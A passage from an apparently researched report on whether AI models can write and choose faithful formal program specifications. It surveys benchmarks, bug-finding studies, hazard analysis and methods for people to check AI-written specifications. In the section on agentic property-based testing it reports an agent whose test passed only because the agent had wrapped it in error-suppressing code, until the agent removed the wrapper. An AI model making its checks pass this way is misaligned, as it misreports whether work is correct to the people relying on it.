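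Tests come closer to checking what a specification means. The evaluator collects correct input-output pairs, alters the outputs to make wrong ones, and checks that the specification accepts every correct pair and rejects every wrong one. This can expose faults that experts overlook. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but automated tests showed that it accepts an empty result for any input, because it never requires the common elements to be in the result.

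A specification can also pass every test and still be useless. Most specifications have a *precondition*, which states the inputs they cover, and a *postcondition*, which states what the output must be for those inputs. Nair and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad specification for the requirement "given an integer *x*, return any larger integer". The postcondition was right, but the precondition was "false", so the specification covered no inputs and every program satisfied it. It still accepted all six correct input-output pairs and rejected all six wrong ones, because the tests checked only the postcondition. The experiment did not measure how often models write such specifications.

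Tests can also reject a faithful specification. One VERINA task asks for a list in ascending order without duplicates, much like the faulty vericoding item that accepted the empty list. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a specification that requires strictly ascending order, no repeats, and the same numbers in the output as in the input. This appears faithful, yet it scored zero on both correct and wrong pairs because the test software could not get Lean to evaluate the formula. Across the four set-ups, 469 of 756 attempts did not pass the tests, and the test software reported an error in 357 of those. For the other 112, Nair and colleagues lacked the evidence to say that the specification was at fault.

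The strictest test is to prove that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference specification, meaning that each implies the other. *CLEVER* requires such a proof for 161 exercises from HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems, and hides the reference from the model. The proof covers every possible input. *VERINA* objects that this method needs a correct and complete reference, which a real project would not have.

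Equivalence proofs are also hard to find. An automatic search by Nair and colleagues succeeded on at most 2% of the VERINA tasks in any setup and on none of the CLEVER tasks. The specification for removing duplicates was not proved equivalent to its reference either, although the two describe the same lists in different terms. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, a language model compared 29 pairs of human-written and AI-written specifications and proved nine pairs equivalent. It proved only one direction of the equivalence for three more pairs, which manual inspection found to be equivalent.

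The reference specification can be wrong too. One CLEVER exercise asks for the area of a triangle with side *a* and height *h*. The reference was evidently meant to require a result of 0 if *a* is 0, and otherwise a result satisfying 2 × result / *a* = *h*. But its author applied the condition "if *a* is 0" to the whole formula, so the reference requires nothing for any other *a*. For a side of 2 and a height of 3, it accepts an area of 999. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification correctly required *ah*/2 for nonnegative sides and heights, so no valid proof could show that it was equivalent to the reference. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* was followed by a corrected version of CLEVER from the same researchers.

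### A low score that experts share

The difficulty of finding proofs explains a puzzling result in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*. The study gave six models the description and Python solution for each of the 164 HumanEval exercises and asked for a specification in Rocq. Its scoring method, COINS, checks each specification against individual test cases instead of using equivalence proofs. It puts the values from a test case into the specification and asks a language model to prove that the specification accepts the case, with Rocq checking the proof. A specification succeeds only if a proof is found for every correct case, about 756 per exercise on average, and no proof is found that it accepts any of ten wrong outputs.

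Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest score, 28.05%, followed by GPT-5 with 15.24% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 14.63%. DeepSeek-V3.1 came last with 1.22%. Experts' specifications for the same exercises scored only slightly higher than Gemini's, at 30.5%, although researchers with years of experience had spent several person-weeks writing and cross-reviewing them. It is unlikely that more than two-thirds of the experts' specifications were wrong. More plausibly, the model doing the proving failed on at least one of the hundreds of cases. COINS cannot distinguish a bad specification from a good one whose proof was not found.

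The 28% is best read as the share of Gemini's specifications with strong evidence in their favour. That evidence comes mostly from the correct cases, because the tests with wrong outputs eliminated no specification that had passed the other tests. The study takes this as a sign that the specifications were precise. However, the language model first judged whether a specification accepted a wrong output, and attempted a proof only if it judged that it did. A specification that was too weak would have passed if the model wrongly judged that it rejected the wrong outputs.

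Many specifications did not compile, including 22% of Gemini's and 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Nearly half of the compilation errors among the three best models came from confusing types, such as two kinds of whole number that Rocq treats as different. Compilers report these errors immediately, so they do little harm compared with a specification that compiles but has the wrong meaning.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one for an exercise that asks for the longest string in a list, or the first of the longest if there are several. For a non-empty list, the specification required the result *s* to be in the list and to have the greatest length. It then tried to express "first" as follows:

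For every position *i* that holds *s*, and every position *j* that holds a string of the greatest length, *i* ≤ *j*.

The specification works as intended on the list "ab", "cd", where "ab" is at position 0 and "cd" is at position 1. The two strings tie for longest, and the right answer is "ab". The specification accepts "ab" because 0 is no greater than either position, and it rejects "cd" because 1 is greater than 0.

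For the list "a", "a", the right answer is "a", which is at positions 0 and 1. The formula covers *every* position *i* that holds the answer, so when *i* is 1 and *j* is 0, it requires 1 ≤ 0. No output can satisfy this. The specification is too strong, and it fails whenever the right answer occurs more than once in the list. A repaired version would require *some* position *i* that holds *s* and comes no later than any position *j* that holds a longest string.

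The only mistake is confusing "every" with "some". A developer might not find it quickly, because the only symptom would be a correct program failing verification, which could also happen if the prover were too weak.

### When the program is already wrong

Developers often already have a program and want to know whether it does what they asked for. An early study, *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), tested this by having GPT-4 and StarChat generate postconditions from the source-code comments for 840 Java methods in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs. According to Lahiri, the postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that an established tool had missed. Those models are long out of date. Catching a bug is also easier than writing a faithful specification, because it takes only one correct condition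 that the program violates.

Wang and colleagues tested the harder task on 500 programming-contest problems, with one correct C program for each and 903 incorrect ones in total. People had written the originals, and the programs averaged 33 lines. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each wrote a specification from the problem description and one program, without being told whether the program was correct. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification. If the specification is faithful, the proof should fail for an incorrect program.

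The models were given the program because a proof about C code depends on the code's details, such as what stays true on each pass through a loop. On the correct programs, 9% of their specifications passed verification when they had only the description and the function's inputs and outputs. Adding the code raised this to 18%, and giving them the code without the description raised it to 23%.

One problem, which asks for the number of cells in a rhombus of order *n*, shows why. The rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each later one adds all the cells that share a side with the previous one. A correct program returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only this program, it wrote that the result must equal 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, and Frama-C proved this at once. When it was also given the description, it defined the number of cells step by step, starting from 1 and adding 4(*n* − 1)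 cells at order *n*. This definition follows the requirement more closely, but proving that it agrees with the program's formula requires induction, and Frama-C's automatic provers did not find a proof.

Suppose the programmer had mistakenly written 2*n*(*n* + 1) + 1, which gives five cells for order 1. A specification copied from the program would repeat the mistake, and Frama-C would prove it just as easily. The step-by-step definition would expose the mistake because it starts from one cell. A bug in the program can therefore end up in the specification, because the code is already exact and restating it is the easiest way to write something that passes verification.

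Wang and colleagues call a specification *misled* if it passes verification because it matches the behavior of an incorrect program. The table divides the syntactically valid specifications for the 903 incorrect programs into this and other categories.

| Model | Valid syntax | Faithful | Verification failed, but specification wrong | Misled | Too weak | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
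| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 156 | 27 | 6 | 303 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 103 | 48 | 35 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 | 109 | 36 | 33 | 116 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the incorrect programs. The figure for GPT-5.5 may be too low, because its specifications were more complex and the classification software often could not handle them. In a sample of 50, human reviewers judged 15 of its specifications correct, while the software found seven.

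The misled and weak specifications are the dangerous ones because they let incorrect programs pass. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 of them, far fewer than the other two models, so 3.7% of the incorrect programs passed, compared with 25.2% of the correct ones when the model saw both the description and the code. If a developer submitted equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, about 13% of those that passed would be incorrect. Passing is useful evidence, but much weaker than people expect from a formal proof. Failing is even weaker evidence, since three-quarters of the correct programs failed too.

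Wang and colleagues tried to make models rely less on the code when writing specifications, using a workflow called RULER. The model first works out from the description alone what the program should do. It then writes a specification and revises it in response to Frama-C's results, and an AI judge can end the revisions even if verification still fails. Across the three models, success rose from 18.5% to 24.3% on correct programs and from 25.0% to 29.5% on incorrect ones. On incorrect programs, however, revision slightly reduced GPT-5.5's success, from 28.4% to 27.8%. A failed proof might mean the specification needs repair or the program is wrong, and GPT-5.5 could not reliably distinguish the two.

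HoarePrompt, a method without formal proofs, did better on a subset of 200 problems. A language model reasons through the program in ordinary language and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of incorrect ones. The best formal workflow accepted only 33% of the correct programs. On these problems, verifying programs against AI-written specifications worked no better than asking a model directly whether they were correct.

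### Splitting the requirement first

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, obtained much higher scores with a system called VeriSpecGen. It works from the description and never derives the specification from a program's code. For a request to find the most frequent element of a list, it proceeds as follows:

1. A language model splits the description into *atomic requirements*, each stating one behaviour that an example can test. Here there are three: the list must not be empty, no element may occur more often than the result, and a rule decides ties.
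2. The model writes tests for each requirement and records which requirement each test belongs to. The tests include correct outputs, wrong outputs and inputs that the precondition should exclude.
3. The model writes a Lean specification, with separate clauses for separate requirements where possible. Lean's automatic prover checks it against every test, and a language model judges the cases that the prover cannot settle.
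4. If a test fails, the record identifies the requirement involved. For the list 1, 2, both numbers occur once and the tie-breaking rule selects 1. If the specification also accepts 2, the model learns that the tie-breaking clause is at fault and repairs it without rewriting the rest.
5. Once all the tests pass, the model looks for new ones that break the specification. If it finds any, the repairs resume.

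Ye and colleagues scored the results on VERINA's own tests, which the system never saw. They also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Revision based on the model's own judgement | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Revision based on tests, without splitting the requirement | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| VeriSpecGen without step 5 | 81.0% | 48.9% |
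| Full VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

Tests alone helped Claude Opus 4.5 little more than its own judgement did, and with them the smaller Qwen model did worse than it did in a single attempt. A failed test shows that something is wrong but not where, so a model may damage a correct clause while trying to fix a faulty one. The large improvement came from splitting the requirement into parts and tracing each failure to one of them.

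Training can improve this skill to some extent. Ye and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on records of how VeriSpecGen had split requirements and repaired specifications, and its score rose from 14.7% to 30.3%. Training it only on the finished specifications lowered the score to 9.5%.

VeriSpecGen has a weakness that the VERINA score does not capture. It labels the expected outputs in its own tests by running a program that a language model also wrote. As with the RISC-V interpreter, one misreading can then affect both the program and the specification, and no internal test will reveal it. VERINA's hidden tests caught such errors in the study, but someone using the system on a new problem would have no such tests.

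### What the numbers support

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.6% under COINS, 59.0% in a single attempt on VERINA and 86.6% with VeriSpecGen. The first two figures differ so much partly because the exercises and formal languages were different, and partly because a good specification can fail under COINS if one proof among hundreds is missing. None of these percentages measures how often AI formalises intentions correctly in general.

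Given a clear description of a small program, a frontier model from late 2025 could write a specification that agreed with hidden tests about six times in seven, provided it split the requirement into parts and tested each part. Its first attempts were much less reliable. Models that were also shown a faulty program sometimes copied the fault into the specification, and a stronger model still did this, though less often.

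A larger system needs many such translations to be right. If a specification had twenty parts, each with an 86.6% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the whole would be right about 6% of the time. This is not a forecast, because real errors are not independent and reviewers would catch some of them, but success on short exercises does not carry over to a long specification.

All these results concern software, mostly short functions for which anyone can compute the right output for a given input. VeriSpecGen's tests depend on those outputs, and a system that screens requests for synthetic DNA has no comparable source of right answers.

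## Can AI work out which properties need proving?

Developers never write down much of what a program should do. An image decoder should report the right width, a database should return every matching row, and programmers rely on hundreds of other rules like these. A *logic bug* violates one of these unwritten rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls the rules invariants and points out that breaking them rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. The program returns a wrong answer instead of crashing or hanging, and only someone who knows the rule can tell. A model that finds logic bugs must therefore first work out the rule, so the study is one of the closest measurements so far of whether AI can identify the properties that need proving.

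### Finding bugs with and without the rule

Anthropic's researchers collected 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli. The model received the source code from before the repair and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A grader then ran those inputs on both the faulty and the repaired version, and counted the bug as rediscovered if any input produced different results. For example, if a decoder garbled the last row of odd-width images, any odd-width image would count. Each method had three runs per bug and had to succeed in only one.

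In the blind trials, the model had only the code and had to infer the rule. In the informed trials, the researchers also supplied the rule that the bug violated. They tested four methods with Claude Mythos 5:

- In *agentic code review*, the model reads the code, forms guesses about what might be wrong and tests them.
- In an *informal correctness proof*, it argues in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, and a step it cannot justify points to a bug. No proof checker takes part.
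- In fuzzing, it helps a random tester choose inputs.
- In *symbolic execution*, a separate engine runs the program on symbols instead of particular values and solves for inputs that would lead to a given result.

| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

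The low informed score for symbolic execution was mostly due to the engine. In that trial, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two.

Once it had the rule, Mythos 5 found nearly all the bugs, so it could follow the code and construct a revealing input for almost all the ones it had missed. The rule helped informal proofs more than code review, with gains of 13 and nine bugs respectively. That makes sense, because a proof needs a statement to prove, while a reviewer can look for anything odd.

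The gap still doesn't isolate how well the model infers properties, because a rule about one function also reveals which function to read, and SQLite is a very large program. The SWE-Proof experiments had the same problem. A trial that gave the model the function's location without the rule would separate the two effects.

The blind scores could also be too high or too low. The grader counted a successful input as evidence of correct reasoning, but one input in 1,000 may succeed by luck. A model that missed the target bug may still have inferred other rules correctly. The benchmark runs exposed 316 further bugs in these old versions, according to an AI judge that verified the findings and removed duplicates. Maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them.

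Finding a logic bug takes one correct rule in the right place, while a specification needs all the rules that matter. Every bug in the benchmark broke a rule that somebody eventually noticed, so the study cannot measure how well a model finds rules that nobody has thought of.

### Nine models and a memory test

Newer models did much better. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Help Net Security gives scores for only these three of the nine models tested.

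A model might remember a bug from its training data, so the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 claimed to recall three, but claimed to recall invented bugs about as often. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024, and at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards.

Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none in code review, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Mythos 5.2 found ten of the other 12, and memory may explain this much higher rate. But those 12 may just be easier, since Opus 4.5, which remembered none of the bugs, also did better on them, finding four. Nine bugs is a small sample, but the improvement on them suggests that newer models are better at inferring rules. Memory could also have hidden part of the gap between blind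 and informed trials, because it could raise the blind scores, while the informed scores were already close to the maximum.

The researchers then looked for unknown bugs. Code review found a flaw that could let the Caliptra security chip run unverified firmware, and another that could give an ordinary macOS user full control of the machine. Informal proofs found several dozen faults in the Rust compiler and more than 100 in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether a program can safely run inside the operating system's kernel. Rust's designers promise that code written in the safe part of the language never accesses freed memory, and the eBPF verifier's purpose is similarly clear. Informal proofs, the method that gained most from being given a rule, were thus very productive on software whose most important rule was already public. The researchers name "forming the hypothesis given only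 the source code" as a continuing challenge.

### Turning fuzz tests into specifications

Existing tests can supply a property that the code does not state. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a software verification company, that took properties from tests on a large scale. The software came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs random tests, called fuzz tests, on open-source programs. Each fuzz test passes arbitrary data to one library function, the entry point, and reports any crash.

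Claude turned each fuzz test into a specification that covers every input that meets stated conditions, not just the inputs the fuzzer happens to try. For a test that feeds random bytes to an image decoder, the specification requires that no permitted string of bytes makes the decoder crash. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. RBC-Ukraine reports that the proofs covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they came to 180 million lines, about ten times the length of the first Riemann proof.

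The work exposed hundreds of errors, some of which had survived years of testing. One image decoder failed only when it had about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, a case that a fuzzer trying mostly small files would be unlikely to reach. In a decompression program, a counter could drop below its minimum and wrap round, which could make the program write outside its memory. Claude repaired the faults it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs.

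Claude proved the properties for compiled machine code instead of source code, so the compiler errors that worried GPUVerify's audiences could not have occurred after the proof. But Anthropic warns that verified software can still have bugs and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. Each program was a single self-contained file and was single-threaded, meaning it did one thing at a time. The programs were compiled for RISC-V processors and ran in a mathematical model of Linux. Most servers use other processors and run many threads at once, so their operators would need further proofs.

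People had already made the most important choices about what to prove. Developers had chosen the entry points when they wrote the fuzz tests, and the rule against crashing is part of the method. A decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy that rule, and so would a careless repair that made the decoder refuse every large file. The project is strong evidence that AI can formalise and prove a simple property across much ordinary software, but much weaker evidence that AI can choose which properties to prove.

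### Agents that choose for themselves

Other projects leave more of the choice to the AI. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers properties of Python code from function names, comments and documentation, then writes tests that search for inputs violating them. For example, the agent, which runs on Claude, tested a function in the numerical library NumPy that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. It used the fact that such numbers are always positive, and found that the function sometimes returned negative ones. In another package, the agent inferred that cutting a dictionary into pieces and joining them again should restore the original, and found that the function for cutting it returned the first piece over and over.

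The agent also checked whether its tests were meaningful. One test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed errors, which made it the testing equivalent of a vacuous specification. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug.

In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, the same researchers report that Claude Opus 4.1 produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 packages. Of the 50 they reviewed, 56% described real bugs, and 32% described bugs worth reporting to the maintainers. When the model scored its own reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. Opus 4.1 is an old model by now, but one of its mistakes would be hard for any model to avoid. It assumed that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday, and found years in which it did not. The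 maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can return dates in the older Julian calendar, which Python reads as modern dates. Orthodox Easter in 2024, for example, fell on Sunday 5 May, which is 22 April in the Julian calendar, and 22 April 2024 in the modern calendar was a Monday. The property was sensible, but only the maintainers could decide whether to change it or the code.

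If an agent infers rules while reading code but doesn't write them down, and then reports no bugs, nobody can tell whether the code was sound or the agent inferred the wrong rules. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system called CODE-AUGUR that writes the inferred rules into the program as assertions, which are conditions the program tests as it runs. One might require two parts of a media file to agree on the number of channels. People can read these assertions and dispute them. A fuzzer, a tool that generates test inputs, then searches for inputs that violate an assertion, guided by how close it gets. Each violation needs review because either the code or the assertion may be wrong. On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found between 34% and 370% more bugs than other AI agents, including the winner of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

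Some developers let agents choose what to verify formally, as Don Syme does with a system called Lean Squad. In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads the coding assistant Claude Code at Anthropic, reported that he had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news, but deny that such a run can show that the code is correct.

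Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells verification services and gains if customers believe that experts are still necessary, but their argument can be judged without trusting them. The SDK was in TypeScript. Claude described it in Lean, or sometimes in the modelling language TLA+, and the proofs apply only to that description. If Claude left out what happens after an error, or assumed that two events never overlap, the proofs would still succeed. Such a mistake seriously weakens a claim that no bugs remain. It does limited harm to bug-finding, because a bug found this way can be confirmed in the original code.

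Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a program for storing data across several machines, implements a method called Raft. Claude returned roughly the description in the original Raft paper's appendix, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to how Etcd works. Across frontier models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

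They also use a queue to show how many choices come before a proof. Several threads add items to the queue and remove them, and a verifier might prove any of four properties:

- Memory safety: the queue never touches memory it should not.
- Lock freedom: some thread can always make progress.
- Ordering: items come out in the order they went in.
- Linearizability: the threads' operations always have the same results as if they had happened one at a time on an ordinary queue.

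A queue that discards every item it receives is memory-safe, never makes a thread wait, and never returns items in the wrong order, because it returns none. It fails only the fourth property, because an ordinary queue would return an item that had just been added. An agent that selected only the first three properties could prove all of them, but the program would still be useless.

With more work, developers can prove that the code matches its description. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how developers verified a rule in the Monad blockchain that makes accounts keep a reserve for fees. They started from a written design, before any code existed. They chose to prove fee solvency, which means roughly that senders can pay for the transactions the network accepts, and within a few weeks the attempt exposed a bug in the design. Later they proved that the C++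 function was equivalent to their model. They still list many other properties worth proving.

### Where properties come from

Source code is the richest source of properties and usually the only complete one. Its best-known weakness is that an existing bug can pass into the specification, but it also contains little about where the program runs. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) compares the severity that Claude Mythos Preview assigned to 27 published vulnerabilities with later assessments by maintainers and independent scorers. Fourteen ratings did not match, and 13 of those were too high. Mythos rated eight of the vulnerabilities as critical, and later assessments confirmed only one of those ratings. For the workflow program Temporal, it described an attacker who could control other users' workflows. The maintainers rated the flaw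 as low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Code shows what an attacker could do with a credential but often not who holds one, so an AI that ranks properties from code alone may spend its effort on the wrong ones.

Tests record the expected results for cases that somebody thought of, and that person often wrote the program too. Maaz and colleagues note that a developer who does not think to test an unusual case probably did not consider it when writing the code either.

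Documentation comes closer to what developers intended, but it often omits those intentions where they are needed. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 projects with more than 17,000 configuration options. The projects accepted 162 combinations of settings whose intended behaviour was not documented. In one case, the first setting required clients to prove their identity with certificates. The second should only have delayed that check, but it disabled it, and the fault lasted 21 years. A model could infer the right property here from the purpose of the two settings. In other cases, two people might reasonably want opposite behaviour, and the intended behaviour would have to be documented before anyone could call either a bug.

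After an accident, investigators turn the failure into a property by stating the rule that the system broke, and engineers check that the system cannot break that rule again. The informed trials in the logic-bug study show how useful such a rule is to a capable model. But incident records contain only failures that have happened and been noticed. They could not have supplied the property violated by the 25-year-old flaw in Bash before someone discovered that flaw.

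*Hazard analysis* starts with the losses engineers want to prevent, such as deaths or stolen money, rather than with the software. Engineers then work backwards to the conditions that could cause those losses. In one established method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the analyst examines each action by which one part of a system controls another. The analyst asks what happens if the action is missing when needed, occurs when it should not, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or ends too soon.

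*The Bug That Shipped*, from Vagabond Research, illustrates this with a small program that sends a request to an outside service, such as a payment provider. If the service doesn't respond, the program waits one second and resends the request, then waits two seconds, and so on. The action to examine is resending the request.

| Question | Hazard | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| What if it is missing? | A payment fails although the provider has recovered | The program retries after a temporary failure |
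| What if it occurs when it should not? | The payment went through but the reply was lost, so the customer pays twice | No order leads to more than one charge |
| What if the timing is wrong? | Thousands of clients retry at the same moments and overwhelm the provider | Waiting times vary between clients |
| What if it goes on too long? | Every worker is waiting, and nobody can serve new requests | Retries never occupy all the workers |

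In more than 3,000 trials, Vagabond Research had five frontier models write code with ten common faults of this kind and then review it. The models caught the critical fault 13% of the time when simply asked to review their code, and every time when asked what could break in production. Reviewers had called the logic of the program above sound, but all of them explained the third hazard in the table when asked about 1,000 simultaneous clients.

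This resembles the difference between blind and informed trials, and it suggests that models can identify many hazards that they don't mention unless prompted. But it is one person's informal test, and a question about 1,000 simultaneous clients nearly reveals the answer. The four questions of a hazard analysis are much less specific. If they worked even half as well, they would be an easy improvement on an open request for properties, because a model can do the tedious work of applying them to every action in a large system. A person would still have to review the resulting table, which would contain many unimportant entries.

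Hazard analysis can also miss problems that lead to losses nobody listed at the start. For the payment program, nobody listed loss of privacy. If the program also saved card numbers in an unprotected log file, the four questions about retries would not reveal it.

### Why no proof can show that the list is complete

Suppose an AI has used all these sources to produce a list of properties. The list is complete if every behaviour that satisfies all the properties is acceptable to the people concerned. Proving that the list is complete requires a formal definition of "acceptable", because without one there is no theorem to prove. Given a definition, a prover may be able to show that the properties imply it. But the definition is itself a specification, so someone would still have to check whether it leaves out something people care about.

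This argument still applies to a more capable AI, because the difficulty is not in finding the proof. People may also have concerns they have never put into words and would recognise only when they saw a behaviour they objected to.

A checker can prove a specification complete in a narrower sense. For example, it can confirm that the repaired sorting specification allows only one output for each input, so no requirement on the output can be missing. But the specification doesn't cover whether the program also sends a copy of the list to a stranger. A specification proven complete for the behavior it describes may therefore leave out other behavior that matters.

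Even an incomplete list of properties can make software much safer. Some properties are desirable in almost any program, whatever its purpose, such as not crashing, not writing outside its memory and having no data races. Claude did not need to know what the 123 libraries were for to prove that their entry points would not crash. In *FM Meets AI*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz give agents such as Claude Code skills for selecting a property, running a suitable verification tool and interpreting the result, so that developers without training in formal methods can use such checks.

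A specification can also rule out harms that nobody has named, by permitting a short list of effects and forbidding all others. The RISC-V agent did this when it required that a jump leave memory and every other register unchanged. Restricting access works similarly. Anthropic found that OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, let unauthenticated clients reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before it checked whether the feature was switched on. A rule that unauthenticated clients cannot reach disabled features protects against every bug in those lines, even undiscovered ones. TechRadar reports that Anthropic prefers this approach to finding vulnerabilities one at a time.

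These measures narrow the gap in places engineers can predict, and systematic hazard analysis extends them to harms specific to one system. The evidence also shows their limits. Logic bugs are by definition violations of a program's particular rules, so a rule against crashing will miss most of them. A rule that nothing else may change applies only to things the specification mentions. That limit is manageable for a processor's registers but much less so for effects outside software.

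Both lean-zip bugs described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* were outside what the proofs covered. So people deciding which properties to add next should start with the parts of a system that have none.

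## How can a person check a specification that an AI wrote?

A proof checker cannot compare a specification with an intention that exists only in someone's head, so a person still has to judge whether an AI's draft matches that intention. *IronSpec* (2024), which presents techniques for testing specifications, starts from the premise that nobody can prove a specification correct. Lahiri likewise holds that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct.

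One way to check a specification is to write it twice, in different forms, and prove that the two agree. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for 3,037 programming exercises. Each exercise has one version of the specification for people to reason about and another that a computer can run on test cases, with a proof in Lean that both accept the same outputs. A reviewer compared the specifications for 300 of the exercises with the exercise descriptions. In nine of the 300, both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so the specification was wrong even though the proof was valid.

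A person can still gather evidence for or against a specification, and there are several ways to do it. Suppose a user tells an AI agent that it may delete files only in the directory /work, and a model offers two formal versions of the rule:

- Candidate A: every path the agent deletes begins with "/work/".
- Candidate B: every path the agent deletes leads to a location inside /work.

Candidates A and B treat some paths differently, although they look equivalent. In a file path, ".." means "go up one directory", so "/work/../home/notes" leads to "/home/notes", which is outside /work. Candidate A allows the agent to delete that file because the path begins with "/work/". Candidate B forbids it because B first resolves the path, which means working out where it leads.

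### Examples and broken programs

The easiest way to check a specification is to compare it against a list of concrete cases, each marked as allowed or forbidden. The user would probably allow the agent to delete "/work/draft.txt" and forbid it to delete "/home/notes". Both candidate specifications match her answers in these two cases, so the cases don't help her choose between them. The path with ".." would help, but only if she thought to include it.

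Tests with examples catch many faults. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote specifications for 110 programs in the language Dafny. When a postcondition was too weak, the tests consistently failed, sometimes on programs that had already passed verification. In a few cases the precondition was too weak or the postcondition too strong, and adding statements that ought to fail helped. A user should therefore list forbidden cases as well as allowed ones.

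*Mutation testing* applies the same idea to whole programs. The tester takes a correct program, breaks it in various ways, and counts how many of the broken versions the specification rejects:

score = broken programs rejected ÷ broken programs tested

Of ten hypothetical broken versions of the file-deleting agent, six delete files such as /home/notes by their ordinary path, and three delete the same files using paths that contain "..". The last moves /home/notes into /work and deletes it there. The user would surely object to this, although the deletion happens inside /work. The table adds a third specification, which forbids all deletions.

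| Specification | Score on the first six | Score on the first nine | Score on all ten | Accepts the correct program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 6/6 = 100% | 6/9 = 67% | 6/10 = 60% | Yes |
| Candidate B | 6/6 = 100% | 9/9 = 100% | 9/10 = 90% | Yes |
| No deletions | 6/6 = 100% | 9/9 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% | No |

Candidate A gets a perfect score unless the tests include a program that uses "..", and candidate B gets one unless they include a program that moves the file first. The score therefore depends on which bad programs the tester thinks of as much as on the specification. A specification that forbids everything always scores 100%, so testers also need correct programs that the specification should accept.

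The *MutDafny* tool (Amaral, 2025) automatically tries to break Dafny programs by making 40 kinds of change to them. Amaral ran it on 794 programs. If a changed program still passes verification, the specification may be weak, or the change may be harmless. Amaral therefore examined a subset of the changed programs that passed by hand and found five weak specifications in real projects, on average one for every 241 lines of code.

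*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a tool that makes such survivors easier to judge. It searches for a changed program that still passes verification and a permitted input for which the changed and original programs give different outputs. A person can then compare two outputs for one input instead of reading a formula. The difference may not be a flaw in the specification, since some specifications, such as one that requires "any integer larger than *x*", are meant to allow several answers.

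### Vacuity checks and expected consequences

A vacuity check tests whether a specification covers any situation and whether it rules anything out. For the deletion rule, a solver would look for one deletion that the specification allows and one that it forbids. Both candidate specifications pass. If a model had limited the rule to paths that begin with both "/work/" and "/home/", the solver would find no such path, and the user would know that the rule never applies.

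Partial vacuity, where a specification covers only some of the inputs it should, is harder to detect. After testing a deliberately useless specification that covered no inputs, Nair and colleagues tried one that covered only positive numbers. It passed the same tests, although it applied to only one of the three intended inputs. It would also have passed a simple vacuity check, which only requires that a specification apply to something. To catch partial vacuity, the user has to list the situations that the specification must cover and test each of them.

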